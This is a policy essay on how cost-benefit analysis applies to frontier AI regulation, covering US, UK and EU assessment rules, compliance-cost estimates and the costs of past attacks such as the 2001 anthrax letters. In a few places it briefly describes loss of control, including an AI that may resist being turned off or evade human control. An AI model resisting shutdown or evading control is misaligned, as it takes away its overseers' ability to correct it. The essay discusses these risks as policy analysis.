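# Cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation for harms with and without historical precedents

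## What an impact assessment asks for and when one is required

Cost-benefit analysis compares a rule's costs and benefits, expressed in money as far as possible. Governments use it to judge whether a proposed regulation is worth having, and US agencies have had to carry it out for their largest rules since 1981. An impact assessment, which Americans call a regulatory impact analysis, is the official document in which an agency or ministry sets out a proposed rule's expected effects. Cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply to AI regulation because the harms that lawmakers most want to prevent differ greatly in how much past experience helps to put a monetary value on them.

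Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system's help, such as a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A rule against misuse can prevent only the uplift, which is how much access to AI increases the chance or scale of an attack compared with other available tools. Loss of control is an AI system acting outside its operators' effective control. It ranges from brief lapses that the operators soon reverse to permanent loss of control.

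People carried out biological, chemical and cyber attacks long before today's AI systems existed, and the deaths, clean-up costs and lost business are on record. An analyst can start from those figures and ask how much AI changes the odds. Operators have lost control of AI systems for short periods, but never on a catastrophic scale, so there is no death toll, cost or frequency to start from. The worst misuse scenarios also go beyond anything on record, since no attacker has killed millions of people with a designed pathogen.

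### The parts of an assessment

A hypothetical US rule would require developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to submit to outside testing, secure their systems and report incidents, at a cost of $300 million a year.

An impact assessment begins with the problem the rule is meant to fix. *Regulatory Planning and Review*, the 1993 executive order that still governs US practice, requires an agency to identify that problem, including any failure of "private markets or public institutions". For the example rule, a plausible problem is that a developer bears only a small part of the loss when strangers use its model in an attack, and so spends less on safeguards than the public would want.

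The next step is to set a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Frontier developers already do some testing, and any testing they would have done anyway counts as neither a cost nor a benefit of the rule.

The agency then considers alternatives, including not regulating at all. The 1993 order directs agencies to consider user fees, marketable permits and publishing information, and to set performance objectives where they can instead of prescribing how firms must behave. An agency writing the example rule would have to compare it with, say, incident reporting alone, or testing for only the largest models. Unless a statute requires something else, the agency should pick the option with the largest net benefits.

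In an impact assessment, the benefit of a rule is the harm it prevents, and the gains from AI that it delays or blocks are a cost. If outside testing delays a useful medical model by three months, the delay counts as a cost, along with the testers' fees and the agency's own budget.

Costs and benefits fall in different years, so analysts discount them, converting future money into a smaller present sum. The choice of rate can decide the result. Preventing a $1 billion harm thirty years from now is worth about $552 million today at a rate of 2 percent, $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent. The estimated benefit of a rule that costs money now and prevents a disaster thirty years later is therefore about four times as large at 2 percent as at 7 percent.

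Agencies value the prevention of deaths using the value of a statistical life, the amount of money they assign to preventing one expected death. They estimate it from what people pay to reduce small risks or accept to take them on. If each of a million people would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is not the price of any one person's life, and it doesn't measure what a family would give to save a particular child.

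The US government has no single figure for the value of a statistical life. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, budget officials' guidance to agencies cited studies with values from $1 million to $10 million but recommended none of them. The officials did advise against varying the value by age. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the value at $9.1 million in 2012 prices, which is more than $10 million today after inflation. The $10 million used here is therefore a round number on the low side. At $10 million per life, the example rule's annual cost equals the benefit of preventing thirty expected deaths.

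Some effects cannot be quantified, and an assessment may describe them in words. Under the 1993 order, agencies must also weigh these effects when they are too important to leave out. The agency must still reach a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs. The hardest question for AI rules is how to do this when the main benefit cannot be quantified, and the order provides no method for answering it.

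### The duty in the United States

In 1981, President Reagan ordered agencies to send drafts of their rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, and to prepare a cost-benefit analysis for each "major" rule, such as one with an impact of at least $100 million on the economy (Congressional Research Service, 2007). President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which his successors have amended. A small unit within OMB, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews the rules.

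The White House's current *Regulatory Planning and Review* (2025) sets two levels of duty. Agencies must assess the potential costs and benefits of any "significant" rule, and a rule may be significant merely because it raises novel legal or policy issues, as almost any rule on frontier AI would. They must do a fuller assessment if the rule is likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or to materially harm such things as a sector, jobs or public safety. In a fuller assessment, the agency must provide its underlying analysis, quantify costs and benefits "to the extent feasible", analyse the feasible alternatives and explain why it prefers its own choice. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) applied the same $100 million test in July 2026. At $300 million a year, the example rule requires the fuller assessment.

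OIRA then has 90 days to review the rule, and the director of OMB may extend this once by up to 30 days. OIRA can clear the rule, ask for changes, or return it with written reasons, and the agency normally may not publish the rule before the review ends. If the agency and the reviewers cannot agree, the president or vice president decides. The order does not cover rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function, except those on procurement and on trade in non-defence goods.

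For three decades, independent regulatory agencies, whose heads the president could not freely dismiss, were exempt from this review. They include the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. President Trump extended the review to these agencies by an amendment in February 2025, exempting only the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove the heads of such agencies at will, and according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, they must now coordinate their rules with OIRA. An AI rule from the Federal Trade Commission would therefore now be subject to White House review of its costs and benefits.

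Whether the mandate reaches too far is still disputed. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want tax and transfer rules exempted because they find that the required analysis gives little useful guidance on such rules (article excerpted in Speck 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

The methods are in a separate document, Circular A-4, which has changed twice in three years. OMB (2003) drafted the original with the president's Council of Economic Advisers and put it through public comment, interagency review and outside peer review. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* reports that the proposed text called for agencies to present results at discount rates of both 7 percent and 3 percent. Agencies then used those rates for twenty years.

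The Biden administration rewrote Circular A-4 in 2023 after public comment and peer review. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the final version raised the default discount rate to 2.0 percent from the draft's 1.7 percent, allowed distributional weights (which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer household), and recommended a global view of costs and benefits. Biden also raised the threshold for requiring the fuller analysis to $200 million.

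The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* notes that Trump revoked the Biden order behind the changes. In January 2025 he also told OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 one. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Joseph Cordes, one of the 2023 peer reviewers, still thinks the 2003 text needs updating, with some caveats.

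The geographic scope and discount rate are technical matters for most rules, but they can greatly change the estimated harm from a catastrophe. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so the main calculation counts about one twenty-fifth of a harm spread evenly over humanity. A higher discount rate reduces the figure further, so the estimated harm from an AI disaster two or three decades away can be modest even before accounting for its probability.

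The reinstatement was part of the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which also requires an agency that proposes one new regulation to identify at least ten to repeal and to offset the new costs by eliminating existing ones. From fiscal year 2026, OMB also gives each agency an annual allowance for the total cost its new rules may add. These limits don't take benefits into account. If the example rule prevented $2 billion of harm a year, the agency would still have to find $300 million in savings from ten other rules.

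Regulations on national security and homeland security functions are exempt from the repeal requirement, and the OMB director may exempt others. An agency would have a fair claim to an exemption for an AI rule framed as a defence against biological or cyber attack, and a weaker claim for one framed as consumer protection. The law professor Michael Livermore observed in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that nothing in the first Trump administration's version, which required two repeals for each new rule, steered agencies towards the largest net benefits. That version may also have changed less than its critics feared. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined from those years would probably have gone ahead without it.

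The present drive is much larger. In July 2026 the administration published plans to eliminate 702 rules, on top of 752 rollbacks it had completed since the previous October, and a White House official told The Spokesman-Review that it expected to meet the ten-for-one goal for the year. OIRA has also made repeals easier. Sidley's *OMB’s Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes an October 2025 memorandum on streamlining OIRA's review of deregulatory actions.

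In an early 2026 rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from new gas-fired turbines, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped giving money values to the health gains from cutting ozone and fine particles, though it still estimated the tons of pollution avoided. The agency said it did this "to ensure the public is not misled regarding the level of scientific understanding" (quoted in McCarthy, *The EPA's New Regulatory Framework*). McCarthy, a state government lawyer writing in his own name, objects that these are among the best-studied benefits in regulation, that the agency justified the change in only four pages, and that it still counted costs in full.

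The consequence for AI is my main reason for dwelling on a turbine rule

If health gains with decades of epidemiology behind them are too uncertain to price, as the EPA now holds, no estimate of harm from a future AI system would qualify, and every AI rule would go forward with its costs in dollars and its benefits described only in words. Other agencies need not follow the EPA. McCarthy thinks the EPA's change may breach the 2003 Circular, though he doubts that the restored text has legal effect, because Congress requires peer review of updates to it. That doubt seems weaker than the rest of his case, since the 2003 text did go through peer review when OMB first issued it.

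### Which instruments need an assessment

British and European officials have similar duties, but theirs also cover proposals for primary legislation. A UK department normally prepares an impact assessment for a government bill or for regulations that would impose large costs on business, using the Treasury's *Green Book*, whose standard discount rate has long been 3.5 percent. An independent panel, the Regulatory Policy Committee, gives an opinion on the assessment's quality. The European Commission assesses any initiative likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board can send back a poor draft assessment, though neither the board nor the UK panel can veto a law.

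| Instrument | Assessment before adoption? |
|---|---|
| US agency rule, $100 million a year or more | Full analysis, with OIRA review |
| Other "significant" US agency rule | Shorter assessment, with OIRA review |
| Act of Congress | None of benefits; the Congressional Budget Office estimates budget effects and some compliance costs |
| US presidential order | None |
| US state bill | Varies; often only an estimate of the effect on the state budget |
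| UK government bill or regulations | Yes, in proportion to the expected cost |
| European Commission proposal | Yes, where significant effects are likely |
| Amendments by the European Parliament or Council | At those bodies' discretion |
| Voluntary accord | None |

Much of what governments have done about frontier AI falls in the rows without a full assessment. The accord on internal controls and outside auditors that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so no agency had to estimate what it would cost or prevent. State legislatures can pass frontier AI laws without weighing benefits against costs, although an agency that later writes regulations under such a law may have to assess them. California, for example, requires an economic assessment of agency regulations with an impact above $50 million. In the EU, the duties for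 general-purpose models, the part of the AI Act closest to the example rule, entered the text during negotiations after the Commission published its assessment of the Act in 2021.

### How far the duty binds

The US duty is strict on paper, but agencies often meet it loosely. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn found that 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 (22 percent) quantified at least some costs and some benefits. Many analyses are a few pages of discussion that staff write after the agency has settled on the rule. Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA returns fewer than 1 percent. OIRA has been tougher at times. In 2001 alone it returned 14 rules and explained what was wrong with them in public letters.

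Companies cannot sue an agency for breaking Executive Order 12866, because section 10 limits the order to internal management and creates no right enforceable in court. Judges can still review the analysis because it goes into the rulemaking record, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets them strike down agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court faulted the EPA for treating cost as irrelevant when it decided to regulate power plants, but did not require the agency to put every advantage and disadvantage into money. McCarthy reads the decision as requiring equal care with benefits, which is a reasonable extension of the Court's logic, although the ruling concerned neglected costs.

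Judges usually accept a missing number if the agency explains why it is missing. In 2013 investment companies complained that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had not quantified how much its data collection would help prevent a financial crisis. The federal appeals court in Washington replied that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, goes further. He thinks a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive even if the agency cannot quantify the reduction in risk, though the agency would do well to run a break-even analysis, which asks how much harm the rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. Loss of control over AI is a close parallel, except that financial crises have happened many times and their cost is known.

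But in 2011 the same court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder nominations of directors because the agency had not adequately assessed its economic effects. The statute behind that rule required the Commission to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, so how strictly a court reviews the economic analysis of an AI rule depends a good deal on what Congress writes into the law that authorises it.

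Opponents challenge most major rules in court, and a typical administration wins about 70 percent of these cases. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore reported in 2020 that, by one measure, the first Trump administration had won only about 10 percent by July 2019. Both figures include challenges on any ground. Administrative lawyers have the impression that most cases are decided on procedure or the agency's legal authority, and few on the substance of its cost-benefit analysis, but there is no firm count.

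All this suggested in mid-2024 that cost-benefit requirements were unlikely to stop a US rule on frontier AI. When a White House wants a rule, its political staff generally override OIRA's objections, and a thin analysis gives reviewers little material for objections. Precise technical rules are easier to challenge because their numbers are good enough for OIRA to argue for a looser or tighter limit. The forecast was vulnerable to a change of administration and to judges becoming less willing to defer to agencies. Trump's return changed the administration and brought the cost budget and the extension of review to independent agencies. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The ruling did not formally change the test for arbitrary analysis, but it matters a great deal for an agency that tries to stretch an old statute to cover AI.

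A frontier AI rule today is more likely to fail because it lacks legal authority or White House support than because its assessment finds that costs exceed benefits. The assessment still matters to the people who must defend the rule.

### Why inaction escapes analysis

The duties described so far begin when an agency proposes something. If no agency proposes a rule on AI, nobody has to estimate the costs of not having one. Livermore argues that catastrophic risks escape cost-benefit analysis mainly for this procedural reason, and that better techniques for valuing them would change little by themselves. OIRA reviews what agencies send it but has very little influence over what they choose to work on. Courts, Congress, interest groups and current emergencies determine those choices, and net benefits have no formal role.

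A reviewer who can only reject rules would do no harm if agencies regulated at every opportunity. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and mandates, which would lead them to propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones. Livermore thinks this is a caricature. Officials' pay does not rise with their agency's reach, industries often lobby to be left alone, and a rule can fall in court after years of work. The law also makes it easier to block a rule than to compel one. Judges can in theory compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but the burden on plaintiffs is so heavy that he calls the provision nearly a dead letter. Citizens can petition for a rule, but courts give agencies great deference when they refuse. The exception he cites is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where a refused petition led the Supreme Court to confirm the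 EPA's authority over greenhouse gases.

He gives several reasons why neglect should be worst for catastrophes. No one is clearly responsible for them, and AI has no counterpart to the EPA or even an obvious default agency. Most of the people at risk can't vote because they live abroad or are not yet born. Politicians also overlook small annual probabilities, though a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike adds up to roughly 5 percent over 50,000 years. He is more cautious about psychology, because people neglect some remote dangers and exaggerate others that are vivid or that they dread. Films about machines turning on their makers could push public concern about AI in either direction.

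His remedy is a Catastrophic Risk Review. The president would start it by executive order, OIRA would lead it with an interagency group, and the public would have at least one chance to comment. The reviewers would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, then recommend agency rules, research funding or new legislation. After an initial effort to clear the backlog, the review would become routine. OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters", using one to urge the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labels for trans fat. Under Obama it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, which produced several hundred proposed changes.

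Livermore concedes that neither effort had overwhelming results and that both may have pulled staff away from better projects. He also warns that OIRA is already overstretched and would need more money. He wants the review to keep to net benefits. The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify action before its probability is established, and a review based on it might look like a departure from OIRA's job. Politics have become less favorable to his proposal since 2022, because a review designed to find missing regulations would now report to a White House that asks for ten repeals with each new regulation.

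Livermore includes advanced AI among the catastrophic risks against which he says useful steps are available and justified "even using current cost-benefit analysis methodologies", but he gives no calculation for it. OIRA's economists could attempt one for misuse from the record of past attacks, but for loss of control they would have no frequency or loss to enter. The first problem they would face there is the problem of method, which Livermore ranks second.

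## Setting the baseline and counting the cost of an AI rule

The cost of an AI rule is easier to estimate than its benefit, because much of the cost is wages and fees that firms already track. Even so, published assessments of AI rules rely heavily on guesses.

The example rule's $300 million a year and the breakdown below are invented, but an analyst would build a real total in much the same way.

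| Cost | Calculation | $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Ten developers at $28 million each, minus the $10 million each would spend anyway | 180 |
| Government | 100 staff at $250,000 each, plus $15 million of computing for tests | 40 |
| Delay | Eight new models a year, each one week late, at $10 million a week | 80 |
| Total | | 300 |

Compliance cost is mostly hours of work multiplied by an hourly wage, plus outside purchases such as testing contracts. The cost of delay depends on how much better the new model is than the one it replaces, since people keep using the old one while they wait. If the improvement is worth $520 million a year to users and the developer combined, each week of delay costs $10 million.

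If a developer withdraws a product because of the rule, the cost includes everything the product would have been worth. The table leaves out this loss and the loss from research that nobody starts because of the rule, and together they could be larger than the costs it lists. Fines don't belong in the table because they move money from a firm to the government without using up resources.

### What developers would do anyway

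The baseline includes the $10 million that each developer would spend without the rule. If the signatories of the White House accord keep their promises, a rule that requires outside testing adds less cost than it seems to. Its benefits also exclude catching a dangerous model that a company's own tests would have caught.

Supporters can make the rule look better than it is by subtracting the cost of voluntary testing while still counting the harm prevented by all testing, including the voluntary tests. Opponents can make the reverse mistake by counting the full $280 million in compliance costs but only the benefits of the tests the rule adds.

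Voluntary testing is also an unreliable baseline, because a company can drop it when money is short or a rival pulls ahead. If five of the ten developers would abandon their testing without a rule, the rule costs another $50 million a year, and its benefits include whatever harm the testing at those five firms prevents. Some developers may test partly to persuade legislators that no law is necessary, and nobody knows how long they would continue if the threat of a law disappeared. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, an agency with more than one reasonable baseline should consider calculating the results against each.

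Other governments' laws are part of the baseline too. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) assumed that the EU would adopt its AI Act as drafted in April 2021, so British firms selling AI in the EU would have to comply with it regardless of UK policy. It expected little voluntary action from other firms because complying was expensive.

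### The UK assessment of 2023

The department published its assessment alongside a white paper on AI. Officials compared doing nothing with three policies. The mildest asked existing regulators to voluntarily apply principles such as fairness and transparency. The preferred policy gave regulators a legal duty to have regard to those principles and set up a central team to help them. The strictest created a new AI regulator with requirements modelled on the EU Act. The table gives the officials' estimates over ten years, in millions of pounds.

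| Policy | Cost to business | Cost to government | Priced benefit | Net present social value | Reduction in AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | 158.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| Duty on regulators (preferred) | 255.4 | 131.6 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| New AI regulator | 7,181.4 | 385.3 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

Net present social value is the priced benefits minus the priced costs, discounted here at 3.5 percent a year. The department reported a net cost to business of £29.7 million a year, which at that discount rate is equivalent to £255.4 million over the ten years.

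To estimate compliance costs, officials started from the EU's figures of £36,981 for each high-risk AI system and £3,305 for each lower-risk system that deals directly with people. They assumed that British firms would bear a tenth of these costs, since the policy put no new obligations on them. They also assumed that 80 percent of the 3,388 companies selling AI and 10 percent of the roughly 573,000 companies using it would act, and that each user would pay half as much as a seller. Their estimate for 2023 was £16.7 million, including £12.8 million for companies using AI. In their log of assumptions, the officials gave all four assumptions their lowest confidence rating, with the note "No evidence to support this estimate".

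Officials calculated the government's cost from staff numbers. They assumed a central team of 50 and a 0.3 percent staff increase at 61 regulators, or about 105 people in total. At £106,000 each, plus 10 percent to correct for over-optimism, this came to £12.2 million a year. They also assumed that a small AI company would take three hours to read a 60-page document, at a cost of £109.

The main benefit officials priced was extra demand for AI from a public that trusts it more. Experts judged that the policy would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Officials multiplied this by 40 percent, because regulation affects two of the five kinds of risk that buyers perceive, and then by 0.12, a figure from a study of online shopping that links perceived risk to the intention to buy. Applied to £11.2 billion of AI revenue at a 10 percent profit margin, this gave £2.7 million for 2023.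 More data sharing added £0.1 million. The £35.9 million total includes no value for prevented harm, although preventing harm was much of the reason for the policy.

The department described the reduction in harm, better-informed consumers and clearer rules for business without giving these benefits a monetary value. It counted £48.4 million of profit that firms would lose when closer scrutiny took some AI systems off the market, but did not estimate the value of preventing the harm those systems would have done.

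Officials priced some of it in a side example but didn't add the result to the total. An outside study had put the cost of workplace discrimination in Britain at £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1 percent of that and regulation could prevent a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. The priced loss of £351.1 million is about £41 million a year, so if the £100 million were an annual benefit, less than half of it would offset the loss. But the study was no longer online, officials could not say what period it covered, and the 1 percent and the tenth were assumptions.

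They also suggested that clearer regulation might raise business spending on AI by £2 billion to £4 billion a year by 2025. Spending is not itself a benefit, but at the 10 percent profit margin officials used elsewhere, it would bring in £200 million to £400 million a year in profit, which they also left out of the total.

The assessment describes two existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work in any field that requires human-level intelligence, but gives no probability, death toll or money value for either. The first is misuse, in which somebody programs an AI to do something devastating. The second is loss of control, in which an AI with a beneficial goal finds a destructive way to reach it and may resist being turned off. The officials thought it prudent to build up the capacity to regulate such risks.

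If we count only the effects the department priced, the best policy is to do nothing, which has a net value of zero. The department chose a policy with a net loss on those effects because officials also compared the options against three objectives (growth, public trust and British leadership in AI) and judged that it did best overall. That choice implies limits on the value of the effects the department did not price. A duty on regulators is better than voluntary principles only if its additional unpriced gains, after any unpriced costs, are worth at least £183.5 million. Rejecting the new regulator makes sense only if its further unpriced gains are worth less than about £7.2 billion. The department stated neither figure, so the public could not debate them.

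Officials tested how the result changed when they varied the number of firms affected, the number of AI systems per firm, the share of systems that were high-risk, and the effect on trust. The preferred policy's priced loss ranged from £260.6 million to £785.9 million. They did not vary the harm prevented, because they had no figure for it.

The system for checking assessments gave departments little reason to fill the gap. The Regulatory Policy Committee explained in *Data Protection and Digital Information (No 2) Bill* (2023), an opinion from the same month on a different bill, that its rating depended only on the estimate of direct cost to business and the assessment of effects on small firms. A department could therefore earn a good rating without pricing any benefits.

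### The EU, California and the US Commerce Department

The EU published two European Commission documents with its draft AI Act in April 2021, the *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) and the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) wrote the study with two consultancies. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) warn against treating the two documents as one source, because Commission staff took most of their financial figures from the study but left out some of its cost categories.

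CEPS and its partners estimated that compliance would cost 17 percent of total AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. The British officials cited a total of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* objected that the study covered only compliance costs. It did not estimate the effects on prices, consumers' trust or products that the Act would ban. Neither EU document estimated the cost of catastrophic harm. The draft Act mainly covered uses such as exam scoring and safety components in machinery.

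The public argument was almost entirely about cost, and much of the dispute over cost was about the baseline. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, gave a much higher estimate of €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion in total by then. Portfolio Adviser quotes Mueller as saying that this excluded forgone investment in AI. CEPS (2021) replied that he had probably applied the 17 percent to all AI investment and left out the business-as-usual factor, which removes what firms would spend without the law.

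The two sides also disagreed about quality-management systems, the documented procedures by which a firm checks its own work. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff say they left these out because most companies making AI already have them. Mueller counted them, and his best-known claim, that the Act would cut a small firm's profits by 40 percent, depends on this choice. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, gives the example of a firm with a turnover of €10 million and a 10 percent margin. It earns €1 million, so a 40 percent fall is €400,000, which is what he expects a firm to pay to build a quality system from scratch. A firm that already has one would avoid most of that cost, and firms pay the set-up cost only once. The Commission's assumption is weakest for start-ups, which may not have such a system yet.

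The share of AI systems that count as high-risk matters at least as much. British officials assumed about 8 percent when they estimated the cost of the EU-style option. In a survey of European start-ups, 33 percent thought they might fall into the category, and using that figure roughly tripled the estimated compliance cost, from £6.7 billion to £21 billion.

California's assessment covered a package of privacy rules, including one that requires businesses to tell consumers when software makes significant decisions about them, such as on loans or jobs, and to let them opt out. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) explains how the state estimated the costs. For this rule, economists assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming per business at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 each. The total was $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each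 later year. For a separate duty to assess privacy risks, they assumed 120 hours per business. The first-year total of $207 million was the average of three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses had to comply.

California's economists also put a dollar value on a benefit of the package. It required cybersecurity audits, and they counted the resulting reduction in losses from cybercrime, a harm with a long record of losses to draw on. They did not estimate the cost of a catastrophe, which the rules were not aimed at preventing.

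The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal was closer to the example rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security wanted companies with the most advanced models or very large computing clusters to report to it every quarter. President Biden's executive order behind the proposal covered models that could help unskilled people make biological weapons or that could evade human control. The bureau estimated only the paperwork. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15, and it did not convert the hours into dollars. At the $100.61 an hour that California used for lawyers, the reports would cost the companies about $500,000 a year in total.

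Trade associations told the bureau that this estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the burden at $570,000 to $815,500 for each firm, or about $9 million to $12 million for all fifteen. Either estimate would be cheap for an early warning of a catastrophe, but the bureau did not estimate the value of the warning. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

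### Estimates of lost innovation

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, believes official estimates of compliance cost are too low. He has good reason to distrust them. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates and found that 76 had never been converted into dollars. But the errors it found went in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

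As an alternative, Rinehart told three chatbots to act as compliance officers and asked how many hours each rule would take. For the first year of the Commerce proposal, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, while the official estimate was 333. For California's automated-decision rule, ChatGPT's range of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the official range. The only consistent result across the three chatbots was that the Californian rules would cost more in later years than the state expected. Rinehart had no logged hours from real firms to check the estimates against, and the estimates may reflect industry complaints in the chatbots' training data. He calls them "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, and they are too unreliable to be used for much more than that.

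His ten-year totals also seem to be about ten times too high because of an arithmetic slip. The risk-assessment rule costs $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine. Discounted at his rate of 2 percent, this comes to between $0.46 billion and $0.71 billion, but he reports $4.4 billion to $7 billion. For the automated-decision rule, the official figures give $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion, but he reports $18 billion to $28 billion. The total he derives from Claude's and Grok's hours for risk assessments, $47 billion to $74 billion, is too high by about the same factor.

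Even when corrected, these estimates measure hours of work and leave out the products that nobody builds. A paper on state and local AI laws from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, addresses that loss. Its author argues that the greatest danger of regulation is slower adoption of AI across the economy, and cites projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world output by 2 to 10 percent within a few years.

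To estimate the cost of a particular rule, an analyst also needs to know what share of that gain the rule would block. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the projected gain is roughly $2 trillion to $10 trillion a year. A rule that blocked 0.01% of the lower figure would cost $200 million a year, and one that blocked 1% of the higher figure would cost $100 billion a year. The projections describe AI as a whole, so an analyst cannot use them to choose between these estimates.

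Regulation may not slow AI adoption. The British officials estimated the monetary value of the opposite effect, in which rules raise trust and people buy more AI. In a European survey they cited, 27 percent of British firms named the risk to their reputation as a barrier to using AI, and 17 percent named the need for new laws. Cato still has a fair point about unseen losses. The officials described both the harm prevented and the lost innovation and investment without putting a monetary value on them, so valuing every omitted effect would not necessarily have favoured their policy.

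An analyst can be more specific about a rule for ten developers, because outside testing would delay identifiable products for a measurable time. If testing delayed each of the example rule's eight new models by a month instead of a week, the cost of delay would rise from $80 million to about $347 million, and the rule would cost about $567 million a year. With no delay, it would cost $220 million a year. The agency could limit the cost of delay somewhat by setting a deadline for the outside testers.

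## What the anthrax letters, Aum Shinrikyo and NotPetya cost, and how regulators have used such figures

To estimate the benefit of a rule against misuse, an analyst needs to know how much harm an attack does. The anthrax letters of 2001, the sarin attacks by the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1994 and 1995, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 are documented in some detail. The number of deaths is fairly certain in all three cases, but estimates of the money lost differ by a factor of about ten for the anthrax letters, and by several times even for single companies that NotPetya hit.

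### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores also contaminated postal buildings and offices that the letters passed through. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

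Ketra Schmitt and Nicholas Zacchia of Concordia University later used government and press reports to estimate the cost of the anthrax clean-up at about $320 million. According to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*, they counted detection work in 26 buildings and decontamination in seven. Their total includes sampling and moving staff to other offices, which probably explains why a later laboratory paper, *Effect of inoculation method on the determination of decontamination efficacy*, cites the same study for a cost of more than $290 million for decontamination alone. Most of the money went on postal buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Anthrax-Contaminated Facilities* gives more than $200 million for these, and a single mail centre in Washington cost about $130 million. *Anthrax revisited* puts the length of the whole clean-up at more than three years.

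Medical spending after the 2001 anthrax letters came to roughly $177 million. The largest part was for preventive treatment that people sought on their own, so the total depended more on how many people were afraid than on how many were ill. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports that laboratories ran more than a million tests on 125,000 samples and that thousands of congressional staff took antibiotics for weeks. The National Academies cite a poll from November 2001 in which a third of Americans were taking precautions with their mail, and nobody has convincingly estimated what those precautions cost.

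| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Zacchia | $320 million | Sampling, decontamination, moving staff |
| Later study of medical spending | $177 million | Treatment, tests and preventive drugs |
| Five deaths at $10 million each | $50 million | Deaths only |
| FBI document reported in the press | Over $1 billion | "Total damage" |
| US health department, 2005 | Up to $5 billion | Lost postal revenue, clean-up, new equipment |

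The first three rows overlap little and add up to about $550 million. The last row is about nine times that total and comes from the economic analysis behind the Department of Health and Human Services' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a rule on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The department counted about $2 billion in lost Postal Service revenue and up to $3 billion in extra funding for clean-up and equipment to sanitise mail.

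I would not use the $5 billion as a measure of harm. The two sums match what the postmaster general asked Congress for in November 2001, before anyone knew what the clean-up would cost, and the Postal Service received less than $1 billion. Some of the lost revenue was due to the recession and the attacks of 11 September, and some went to couriers and telephone companies, which is a loss to the Postal Service but not to the country. But the $550 million leaves out the disruption to businesses and households, so the true cost is probably between the two.

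### Aum Shinrikyo

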